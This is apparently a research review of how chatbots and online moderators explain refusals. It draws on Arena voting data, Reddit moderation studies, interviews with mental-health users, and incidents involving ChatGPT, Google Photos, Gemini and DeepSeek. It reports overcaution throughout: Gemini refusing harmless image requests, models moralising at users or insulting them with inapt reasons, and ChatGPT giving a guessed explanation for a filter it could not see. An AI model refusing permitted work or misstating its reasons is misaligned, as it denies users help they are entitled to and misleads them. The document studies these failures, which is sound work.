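Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose between replies from two anonymous models or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single prompt.

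To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a language model to label the rest. This classifier was 88% accurate on a test set. In an *ethical refusal*, the replying model declined on legal, moral or safety grounds, and in a *technical refusal*, it declined because it lacked some ability or information, such as today's gold price. Pasch counted a reply as a *disclaimer* if the replying model raised either kind of concern but attempted the task anyway.

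| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Voters clearly disliked ethical refusals most, and Pasch suggests that these can seem patronising. But the study counted some refusals as ethical even though they gave no moral reason. Pasch's example is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. Because the category mixes bare refusals with moral lectures, its 8% win rate doesn't show what voters thought of moral reasons.

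The disclaimers are more informative because the voter got both the moral remark and the help. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, how long the replies were and how closely they matched the prompt, an ethical disclaimer was associated with a 7-point lower chance of winning and a technical disclaimer with a 10-point lower chance. The drops for refusals were 37 points for ethical ones and 21 for technical ones. Raising an ethical concern therefore seems to have hurt a reply's chances no more than raising a technical one, as long as the model then did the task. Models may have reserved disclaimers for milder requests, but the figures suggest that voters penalized ethical refusals mostly for the missing help.

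The rival reply could also explain why ethical refusals did worse than technical ones. If one model says it can't look up the gold price and the other states a price, that price may be made up, and some voters will notice. But if the request is for a rude joke and only one model writes it, the voter gets what they asked for. The model that refused would then lose more often over the joke than over the gold price, even if no voter felt judged.

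The same problem affects Pasch's comparison of different prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for content such as violence and hate, flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is plainly harmful.

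That may be true, but the rival model is also more likely to refuse a plainly harmful request. Suppose that, on any prompt, a refusal wins 4% of the time against an answer and 20% of the time against another refusal. If rivals refuse 20% of the harmless prompts and 45% of the harmful ones, refusals will win about 7% and 11% of the time, even though voters are equally tolerant of them in both cases. All these inputs except the 4% are invented. The real records show more ties on flagged prompts (45% against 38%), as we would expect if both models refused more often.

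Pasch's analysis of wording adjusts for the kind of reply the rival gave. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of an ethical refusal was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, while the same increase in similarity to the prompt was associated with a rise of only 1.6 points. Neither measure is quite the same as giving a reason. A refusal can be long because it offers three alternatives, and "I can't help you hack a computer" is similar to the prompt without explaining anything. The result fits the experiments, in which people mildly preferred a reason to none, but it doesn't distinguish a tactful reason from an accusation.

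Chatbot Arena's visitors chose to compare models, and some probably sent a risky prompt just to see what would happen. Someone who really wanted to break into a computer would also vote for the model that helped, and the ratings would not include the view of the computer's owner.

### Explanations for removed posts

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators and their bots remove posts that break local rules. Moderators can choose whether to tell the poster why, much as a model can choose whether to explain a refusal. Reddit's records also show what the poster did next, which a chatbot conversation does not.

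The best-known study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), fitted regression models to a sample of 32 million posts. These models estimate how one thing varies with another while holding other recorded things constant. Users who got an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

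Nobody assigned the explanations at random, however. In a MetaFilter discussion of the study, also titled *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), a moderator of two large subreddits admitted to becoming "much more selective" about explaining removals. Another commenter pointed out that if moderators learn to explain themselves only to people who will take it well, those people will behave better afterwards whether or not the explanation helped. Subreddits that explain removals may also have clearer rules, which would reduce later removals for everyone. A regression can adjust for such differences only if somebody has recorded them.

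Removals can also fall because posters learn to evade the rules, for example by replacing a banned insult with a coded one. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, point out that it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the rule or learned to get round it. This uncertainty matters even more for a chatbot, because a user who rephrases a dangerous request until the chatbot answers it would also stop getting refusals.

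People seem to want explanations. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 907 Reddit users, taken a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Of these users, 37% didn't understand why their post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. Here too, the removals that moderators explained may have been those of posts with the most obvious faults.

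Newer studies support the same conclusion about ordinary posts but give more reason for caution about harmful ones. Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu examined more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* that after a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and write posts that got more upvotes, and that both effects were stronger when users had received an explanation or guidelines.

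Zhou and colleagues studied 11.8 million moderation notices from 2021 to 2025. They counted users as resisting if moderators kept removing an unusually large share of their posts, and as complying if they neither resisted nor sharply cut back on posting. Longer and more elaborate notices were associated with more resistance, and the link was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as an account that was too new. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a long justification makes the intervention feel more serious and provokes people. But notices with more cause-and-effect language were associated with less resistance overall. A short reason might therefore provoke less resistance than a long one, and OpenAI chose roughly that approach for its models.

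This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Every notice contained some explanation, so the study compares styles of explanation and can't show how users would have reacted to no explanation. Moderators probably write longer notices to people who have behaved worse. Most users never resisted. Only 33 of the 480 tested combinations of wording and circumstances gave a statistically reliable result.

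Bots sent about 10.2 million of the notices, and users complied more after hearing from a bot than from a person or from an account shared by a moderating team. The difference appeared for every type of violation and was larger for the serious ones, though some of it could be due to the offences bots deal with, since a user whose account is too new only has to wait. Zhou and colleagues think people take an automated notice as the application of a rule and a human one as a judgement of them. A chatbot may not benefit in the same way, because although it is automated too, it writes in the first person and may have been chatting pleasantly with the user a minute earlier.

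Other users may also see a removal notice on Reddit. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts to compare similar users of two large subreddits, and found that those who had seen explanations given to other people later posted more. Most chatbot refusals have no bystanders to learn from them, and they don't embarrass the user in public. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a Discourse thread about the Reddit research, one forum moderator called public embarrassment infuriating for people who had made an honest mistake.

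### Why moderators keep quiet

Many moderators deliberately withhold reasons. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) describes a community whose moderators kept the settings of their automatic filter secret so that trolls couldn't find loopholes. The filter sometimes deleted legitimate posts by mistake, and the secrecy left the members who wrote them confused.

Secrecy of this kind is common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2020) examined more than half a million removals in 204 subreddits over five months. Moderators often used automatic filters to remove uncivil language and posts by newcomers with too few upvotes. They didn't notify the people affected, and none of the subreddits' published rules mentioned these practices. The 13 moderators interviewed were divided about transparency. Reddit's design often made it hard to notify people, so some of the silence wasn't a matter of policy.

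Companies also worry about loopholes. Blackwell (2025) held workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* with 33 people who work on moderation in the technology industry and civil society. They agreed that good moderation is transparent, but one said that companies avoid transparency because they fear bad actors will game their systems. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) studies a Reddit feature that shows people the relevant rules while they are writing a post. It raises a similar concern that some users would use the guidance to get around the rules.

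None of these sources measures how well withholding explanations prevents people from gaming the rules. A troll can find a banned word by posting variations until one gets through, much as a chatbot user can change a request one detail at a time. An honest member whose post has vanished is less likely to keep trying. Secrecy may therefore hinder honest people more than determined trolls, though it could still stop lazy trolls, who may be the majority.

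Other moderators don't give reasons because explaining is exhausting. On MetaFilter, one had stopped because some people fight every deletion to the end, and another said, "Reasons are for reasonable people". The first moderator quoted above had understood the study to mean that explanations would reduce removals by about 20%, and calculated that explaining every removal would still be more work. Jhaver has also asked whether it is fair to expect this of volunteers, according to Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*. A chatbot doesn't get tired of arguing, so of the moderators' reasons for not explaining, only the fear of loopholes applies to its developer.

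### Refusals in conversations about mental health

When a person asks a chatbot for emotional support, a refusal may hurt them in ways that a vote or a removal record would not capture. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for such support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal themselves, so the survey also asked people to judge examples from news reports and Reddit.

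People rated refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for the effect in the first minutes or hours and 4.07 for the effect over days or longer. The midpoint is 4, so they judged refusals slightly harmful at first and about neutral later. The researchers note that the examples were mostly bad experiences, because people seldom write online about a refusal that went well.

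The refusal itself hurt some of the users. One had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, and when it would no longer talk about a subject, he felt angry and sad, "like I was losing a friend". Another felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help during an online quarrel, despite knowing it was only a machine with safety protocols. A better reason might not have helped either of them much, because they minded losing an ally.

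In other cases, the reason given for the refusal caused the harm. One user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the model replied, "I can't break curses for you." She found such replies insulting. Another had remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The model told him that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt infantilised. He also felt watched, because the model no longer seemed to be on his side and he wondered what would happen to the things he had told it. Both reasons were specific but described requests that the users hadn't made.

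Leaving out the reason would not have reliably prevented the harm. One woman recalled feeling shame both when a model said "I can't talk about that" and when it said she was bringing up something inappropriate. She took both the bare refusal and the accusation to mean that she had done something wrong. One of the professionals expected a hopeless or depressed person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". When a refusal gives no reason, a reader who is already inclined to think badly of herself may assume the worst one.

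The same woman disliked gentle refusals that changed the subject without saying so. She said they felt kinder to newcomers, but once she had learned to recognise the stock phrases, she could no longer tell when the model was answering without restriction. She preferred blunt refusals because they at least showed her that something she said had triggered the system. People in the laboratory liked partial answers that hid what was missing, but each saw only a few replies, whereas she had been using these models for a long time.

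Users also complained about unannounced changes when OpenAI took questions on Reddit about its GPT-5.1 model. The Decoder reported that some had vented about work or played out fictional violence in a game, and found that ChatGPT had passed their message to a different model without their consent. It cautioned that people in that forum are unusually engaged and don't represent most users.

The people Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred reasons that put the fault in the system. One praised the companion app Replika for saying, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This excuse of inability is honest only if the model really is unreliable on the topic and the company hasn't just blocked it. Another user suggested that the model could say it makes mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt her, which avoids this problem.

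Several users wanted the model to ask what they meant before refusing. A question such as "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" would have cleared up the remark about alcohol in one exchange. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid asking about intent to decide whether to refuse, but a model can ask what a user meant without seeming to accuse them.

The professionals were more willing to defend refusals. Most supported sending people in crisis to human help, though one said that a bare crisis number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up on them". The user who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He would probably have voted against the reply if he had rated it at the time. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can leave a distressed person isolated and so raise the risk it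 was meant to reduce. That is plausible, but the argument is conceptual, and Tang's interviews can't show how often refusals have this effect.

### Finding out what the reason causes

Unlike the laboratory ratings, these records cover people's real experiences with refusals. The man who mentioned alcohol was talking about his own life, the Reddit posters came back or stayed away, and the woman who disliked gentle refusals had received them many times. But selection can bias all of these records. Models refuse some prompts and not others, moderators explain when they expect it to help, and people with a painful story are more likely to volunteer for an interview. More data of the same kind, even 11.8 million notices, would make the estimates more precise without removing this bias.

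*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Making offensive posts less visible had no significant effect on how often people visited, what they read or what they wrote, including how much offensive content they produced. The trials didn't test explanations, but a chatbot company could use the same design. For requests its model was already going to decline, the company could randomly assign users a bare refusal or one with a short reason, then record whether they corrected a misunderstanding, found a harmless alternative, gave up, or disguised the request and tried again.

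Such a trial would be easiest to justify for everyday requests like the birthday picture. Choosing at random how to turn away a suicidal person would be much harder to defend, so interviews may remain the main evidence for those conversations. Even a very large trial would reveal little about uplift, because a criminal who learned something useful from the explanation might close the window, and the company would record that the user had given up.

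## Incidents in deployed products

Companies seldom explain a particular refusal in public, but they sometimes do when one becomes news. Outsiders can then compare what users saw and guessed with the company's account.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Around 1 December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the chatbot replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. This happened even when someone asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024) that people had to open a new window to continue.

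Users soon found more names with the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The block seemed to be separate from the model, since it didn't affect programmers who used OpenAI's API (Willison, 2024). Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, described his own case in an *Atlantic* article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). He asked ChatGPT who had founded the centre, and it named two of his colleagues but not him. When he pressed it, it began another answer and then stopped. It responded normally if his name included his middle initial.

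The refusal message gave no reason, so people came up with their own. 404 Media found five threads about David Mayer on a Reddit conspiracy forum. Many posters thought he was David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that features in many antisemitic conspiracy theories. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports other guesses, including that someone had made a "right to be forgotten" request under European law and that OpenAI was blocking an alias of a Chechen member of ISIS. The refusal led people to connect an ordinary name with a banking conspiracy and a terrorist, the kind of offensive association a developer might omit an explanation to avoid raising.

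After the name started working again, The Independent reported that ChatGPT attributed the problem to possible "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". If a separate filter had stopped the reply, the model probably had no record of why, so its explanation would have been a guess.

OpenAI said that internal privacy tools had flagged the name, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters, and told the *New York Times* that it had added David Mayer to the filter by mistake. It told Zittrain that the filter covered a tiny number of names, some because of privacy requests and others because ChatGPT kept making things up about the people. The filter was a patch from early 2023 that OpenAI had hardly changed since.

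The people whose names OpenAI blocked had little in common. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. TechSpot reports that he threatened to sue and that OpenAI then agreed to filter his name. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. Turley told 404 Media that he hadn't sued and that nobody had contacted him. Zittrain, another law professor, had never complained, but OpenAI spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023 and blocked his because of what ChatGPT made up. A press report copied in the AI Incident Database found that ChatGPT would still write the name of Mark Walters, even though he had sued for defamation.

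Zittrain had therefore not asked OpenAI to hide anything, and apparently neither had David Mayer, although it was natural to infer that these people had. Mind Matters thought each of them might have made a formal request, and noted that Zittrain had often spoken about the right to be forgotten. It is awkward for Zittrain if readers believe this, because he argues as a scholar that AI companies should disclose how they shape their models' answers.

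For some of the people ChatGPT refused to discuss, giving the specific reason could have been worse than refusing without one. Explaining that ChatGPT used to call Hood a criminal would have repeated the false claim to everyone who asked about him. Citing a privacy request would have told strangers that the person had something they wanted to keep private.

OpenAI could instead have given one broad explanation for every blocked name, such as "ChatGPT leaves out a few people's names, either for privacy or because it has made false claims about them. We don't say which." Users would still have learned that the person was on the list, but not which reason applied. The Rothschild theory would have been less tempting, and Zittrain's students would have known that a product rule, not a crash, had stopped the reply. The explanation would have been wrong about David Mayer, because neither reason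 applied to him, so OpenAI would also have needed a way for people to report mistakes.

People can now ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that applicants must provide proof of identity and detailed reasons, and that OpenAI weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It doesn't explain what ChatGPT will tell other users after OpenAI grants a request.

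### Searches that find nothing

The racist comparison in the costume example has already appeared in a real product. In 2015, a few months after Google launched its Photos app, the Black software engineer Jacky Alciné complained that it was labelling pictures of him and his friend as gorillas. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). It then stopped the app from using the label. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* reports that Google also blocked "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

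As a result, someone who photographs gorillas at a zoo and later searches their pictures for "gorilla" will not find them. The app is refusing the search without saying so. The user may conclude that they deleted the pictures, or that the search isn't very good. An empty result can therefore mislead people more than an explicit refusal with no explanation would.

An advantage of the silence is that it avoids raising the subject of racism with someone who is looking for zoo pictures and probably isn't thinking about it. If Google fully explained that it blocks the word because the app once labelled Black people as gorillas, everyone who searched for an ape would see the comparison, including children and Black users.

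But the silence also made it easier for Google to leave the problem alone. *Google Photos Labels Black Users as Gorillas*, from bad.technology, dates the discovery that the labels were still missing to 2018. PetaPixel reported in May 2023 that the app still couldn't find gorillas, and the Museum of Failure's undated page describes the block as still in place "nearly a decade later". Once the missing label was well known, its absence no longer spared people the comparison, because every article about it has to retell what happened in 2015.

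Google could have written, "Photos can't label apes and monkeys reliably, so search leaves them out." That would be true if the app still makes such mistakes, and it would attribute the fault to the app. Users would know to scroll through their zoo pictures by hand, and the message wouldn't mention Black people. Curious users could still choose to look up the history.

In August 2026, Google Photos was again refusing some searches of people's own pictures. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported that the app blocked searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints", even where cannabis is legal. The block affected both ordinary search and Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini models.

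It is hard to see what this block protects. The pictures already belong to the person searching, so finding them doesn't make anyone more able to cause harm. The words are also ambiguous, since a gardener may have photographed a weed and a carpenter may have photographed joints. If the app told the gardener that it doesn't help with illegal drugs, it would be accusing him of something he hadn't thought of. If it gave no reason, he might not realise that he could search for "dandelion" instead. The message "Search doesn't accept the word 'weed'" would solve both problems, because it identifies the blocked word without implying anything about why he typed it.

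When a product doesn't respond properly, users also struggle to tell whether the cause is a rule or a malfunction. In a complaint on Google's developer forum, *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, a paying Gemini user wrote that the system had blocked harmless edits to a personal photograph, such as colour correction, without giving an error message or a reason. The user blamed a strict policy on photos, but a technical fault could have looked the same.

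### Gemini and pictures of white people

In February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini app generate images of people. Users reported that Gemini declined to draw white people and explained that such pictures could reinforce harmful stereotypes. Google withdrew the feature after about three weeks. Google's statement, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), confirmed that Gemini had refused some prompts entirely but didn't quote any refusals.

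Gemini's refusals were only part of the scandal. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke" because Gemini had shown historical figures as the wrong race. Many people already suspected that Google had a political aim, so a refusal that cited stereotypes sounded like an admission.

Gemini's reason would probably have offended some people even without the scandal. One of Raghavan's examples of a request that should work is "a white veterinarian with a dog", which contains no stereotype. A user who is told that this picture might reinforce one has to assume that something is wrong with pictures of white people, or with wanting one. The model's explanation in the costume example at least refers to a comparison that racists make, whereas Gemini's explanation, as users reported it, raised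 a moral objection to a request that didn't deserve one.

Google's explanation was much less political. It said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Over time, the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and had treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google never wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. If so, the reason Gemini gave about stereotypes was a justification for a mistake rather than a rule Google had chosen.

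A bare refusal would have removed the reproach, but a user who got a picture of a Black veterinarian and not a white one would still have noticed the unequal treatment. "I may be misreading this, but I'm not able to make that picture" would have been closer to Google's later explanation. OpenAI asked for a similar acknowledgement in its 2024 rules, that a request may have nuances the model has missed. Better wording could have made the mistake less insulting but could not have corrected it.

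The offensive reason may also have been useful because it showed users that Gemini had classed an ordinary request as sensitive. An error message would have looked like a server overload. Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people within weeks, while the gap in Google Photos lasted for years. The historical images probably contributed more to the shutdown than the refusals did, but people can complain more specifically when they are given a reason they can see is wrong.

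### DeepSeek's "current scope"

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for its R1 model. According to Fortune (2025), someone using DeepSeek's own app or website asked R1 about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters in 1989. R1 began to type an account of the massacre, then deleted it and wrote, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope."

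Like "can't", "scope" can refer to either ability or permission. Someone who saw the answer disappear would know that DeepSeek was able to give it, but someone who looked a few seconds later might think the chatbot didn't cover history.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) read the data that passed between five Chinese chatbots and the user's browser. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions likely to be sensitive, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They put all 240 versions to each chatbot five times in March 2025. The table counts the versions that a chatbot blocked at least once.

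| Chatbot | Versions blocked, out of 240 | What a user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | "Let's talk about a different topic." |
| Kimi | 117 | A message that the topic is out of scope |
| DeepSeek | 88 | A message that the topic is out of scope |
| Qwen | 62 | A warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content" |
| Doubao | 14 | "Sorry, I can't answer your question" |

When DeepSeek blocked a reply, the data it sent to the browser gave the true cause, a content filter, but the screen showed a vaguer one. Qwen's message was more informative, but it began by attributing the failure to a connection problem. In one test, Qwen was asked "Who is the leader of China?" and had already sent the browser a correct answer naming Xi Jinping.

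Some of the blocking was also erratic. Filters that checked the question nearly always gave the same result, but others checked the answer as the model wrote it. Of the 349 blocks of this second kind that Ablove and colleagues recorded, counting each version and chatbot once, only 29 occurred in all five tests. A question could be refused as out of scope one day and answered in full the next, which suggests that "scope" did not mean what the chatbot was able to discuss. The filters on questions worked the same way in tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so people outside China also encountered them.

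The experts picked the questions to trigger censorship, so DeepSeek's 88 out of 240 doesn't measure its behavior in everyday use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used a different set of prompts on social issues from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of them in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Those refusals were concentrated on topics sensitive in China, such as the persecution of intellectuals.

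In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models up to 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which makes ordinary caution an unlikely explanation. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu think these rules are an important factor but caution that an observational study can't prove it.

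Some of the models' responses were misleading in other ways. ChatGLM, a Chinese model, responded with an apology that as an AI assistant it could "only provide objective information", which implies that the question wasn't about facts. Another Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

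A vague refusal is better than that, and better than propaganda, because the user knows that something is missing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers judged that 78% of DeepSeek's replies to 32 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese repeated the Communist Party's framing. A user who gets one of those replies has no particular reason to look elsewhere.

DeepSeek's stock reply to questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre is the strongest case against vague refusals, because none of the usual excuses for vagueness applies. An account of the massacre doesn't help anyone commit a crime. DeepSeek could say "Rules in China don't allow this service to discuss the subject" without insulting the person asking or bringing up a demeaning stereotype. A student would then know that the subject is censored and that a foreign encyclopedia might cover it. The vague reply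 mainly protects the censors and the company that has to obey them.

DeepSeek may not be free to mention the rules, but it could still be less misleading. It could say "This service doesn't discuss that subject", which leaves out the cause without suggesting that the chatbot is unable to answer. DeepSeek has already been blunter with programmers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in early 2025 some sensitive requests through DeepSeek's API produced the error "Content Exists Risk", so a programmer could tell that the content was the problem.

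American models can also apply political restrictions that users don't expect. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports tests by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. According to Fortune (2026), researchers in Australia sent identical political prompts about different countries to ten commercial models, including some from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some prompts asked for flyers or poems criticising a government. The models sometimes responded as though a restrictive country's speech laws applied to users outside it.

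An Australian who asks for help with a political flyer and gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether the model avoids all political flyers or is applying another country's law. If the model cites that law, he can point out that he lives in Australia.

### Which refusals become news

These incidents show that particular harms can happen, but not how often. They also can't show how people would have reacted to different wording, because everyone who typed "David Mayer" got the same message.

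The press hears about very few refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal. A single refusal also rarely reveals much. In the paper's experiment, Chinese models were more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country, but a person who asks only about China can't see the difference.

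A refusal is more likely to become news if anyone can reproduce it and it fits a story people already want to tell. ChatGPT's blocked names are an example. A Techdirt reader noticed in 2023 that the name Brian Hood broke ChatGPT, and Zittrain's students told him about his own name at least a year before the blocks became widely known. Neither discovery attracted much attention. The block became famous when a social media post about it went viral, and the name in that post happened to suggest a Rothschild.

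This selection distorts each harm differently. Political offence is probably over-represented, because people share screenshots that make them angry. Private insults probably appear too rarely, since a woman insulted by a refusal to help with her dead father's phone is unlikely to call a newspaper. Criminals won't report that an explanation helped them. Vague refusals that spared someone a racist comparison also go unreported, because that person never knew about the comparison.

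Zittrain wants an independent record of how companies shape what their models say, which would let researchers study refusals that nobody complained about. The Berkman Klein Center already runs a similar database for Google Search, called Lumen, which lists changes made because of legal demands, mostly over copyright. Lumen doesn't yet cover privacy demands, which are harder to publish because an entry naming the person would reveal the request that the refusal was supposed to keep private.

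## Measuring the reasons that models give

Few refusals reach the press, but researchers can collect thousands by sending the same requests to many models. Most of these studies count only how often each model refuses. Those that also examine the reasons find that recent models usually give ethical ones. They also show that it is hard to tell whether the stated reason caused the refusal.

### Sixteen models and 200 harmful requests

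Li and colleagues tested 16 models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They counted four models twice, because these can run with or without a reasoning mode. Each model received the same 200 harmful prompts, of which 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a test set for safety research, and 68 from a collection of real conversations. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to copyright infringement.

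The researchers coded the 3,200 replies in three layers. The first layer records what the reply delivered. For refusals, the second layer records the main reason given, which can be inability, the developer's policy, ethics or none. When a reply gave several reasons, the researchers counted the one closest to the words of refusal. The third layer records the wording, such as whether the reply apologised, condemned the request or offered an alternative. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled the whole set.

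The models refused 77% of the time. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of these refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited policy in 6% and claimed inability in 1%. The table shows how much this varied among eight of the models.

| Model | No reason | Policy | Ethical reason | Apologised | Condemned the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0% | 8% | 94% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 3% | 73% | 40% | 55% |
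| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 3% | 87% | 4% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 6% | 89% | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 3% | 89% | 0% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 4% | 92% | 1% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 21% | 75% | 4% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 12% | 18% | 0% | 10% |

GPT-4o nearly always apologised and gave no reason, mostly in the same words. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an ethical reason and hardly ever apologised. GPT-4o's refusals fit the one-sentence refusals that OpenAI asked for in 2024, and GPT-5.3's fit the brief reasons it asked for later. But under OpenAI's later rule, models were also not supposed to explain themselves to users who state an illicit purpose. At least one of the 200 prompts, a question about where to stab someone to paralyse them, stated such a purpose, and GPT-5.3 left out the reason in only 9% of its refusals.

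Li and colleagues counted any reason based on harm or illegality as ethical, so the 70% figure includes more than moral lectures. In one of the examples they used to instruct GPT-5.5, a model advised someone against bypassing the heat protection on a coffee roaster because of the risk of fire. The researchers labelled this reason as ethical, though few people would feel accused by a fire warning.

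The last column of the table is a better guide to how often refusals are insulting, because it counts only replies that called the request or its purpose wrong. About 62% of all the refusals did this. The two measures can differ considerably for one model. At least a quarter of GPT-5.3's refusals gave an ethical reason without condemning anything, perhaps by naming a kind of content the model doesn't produce.

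The coding also doesn't record how specific a reason is. "I can't make images that could demean someone" and a full account of the racist comparison between Black people and monkeys would both count as ethical reasons. So these figures show that models often give reasons, but not how often those reasons contain detail that could create an offensive association or provide uplift.

### Apologies and unwanted concern

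OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. The published rules don't explain the change, since many of OpenAI's approved replies still began with "Sorry" in late 2025. The newer models didn't consistently make up for it by expressing more sympathy or by agreeing with part of what the user said, but they often offered help with something else, as GPT-5.3 did in 85% of its refusals. None of the 16 models hedged with a phrase like "I don't think I can do this".

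Refusals of prompts about suicide or self-harm were the gentlest, but about 40% of them still condemned the request. Li and colleagues contrast this with British clinical guidance that professionals should not judge people who harm themselves, and point out that many of these people already feel ashamed.

Some of these condemnations are milder than the label suggests. In one of the researchers' examples, a user seemed to be asking how to die by overdose, and the model replied that it was "not safe or ethical" to assist with self-harm. Strictly, this is a judgement of the model's assistance, but a suicidal person may well hear it as a judgement of them. In another example, a model said it was sorry the user was struggling and suggested a friend or a helpline, without explaining why it wasn't answering. Li and colleagues labelled that reply as giving no reason, so the bare refusals in their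 figures may include sympathetic ones.

Models also expressed concern in response to violent and sexual requests, sometimes in a way that implied the user was mentally ill. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, recommended a mental health professional to the user who had asked about paralysing someone. When another user asked for chatrooms that share child sexual abuse material, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and gave the number of a helpline for people struggling with attraction to children.

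The second of these replies seems easier to defend. Someone who asks where to find abuse material has given a fairly strong sign of the problem the helpline exists for, and giving them its number might prevent abuse. The question about the knife could have come from a novelist. The same sympathetic sentence can therefore be a reasonable response to what the user said in one conversation and have no basis in another, and counting sympathetic sentences doesn't separate the two cases.

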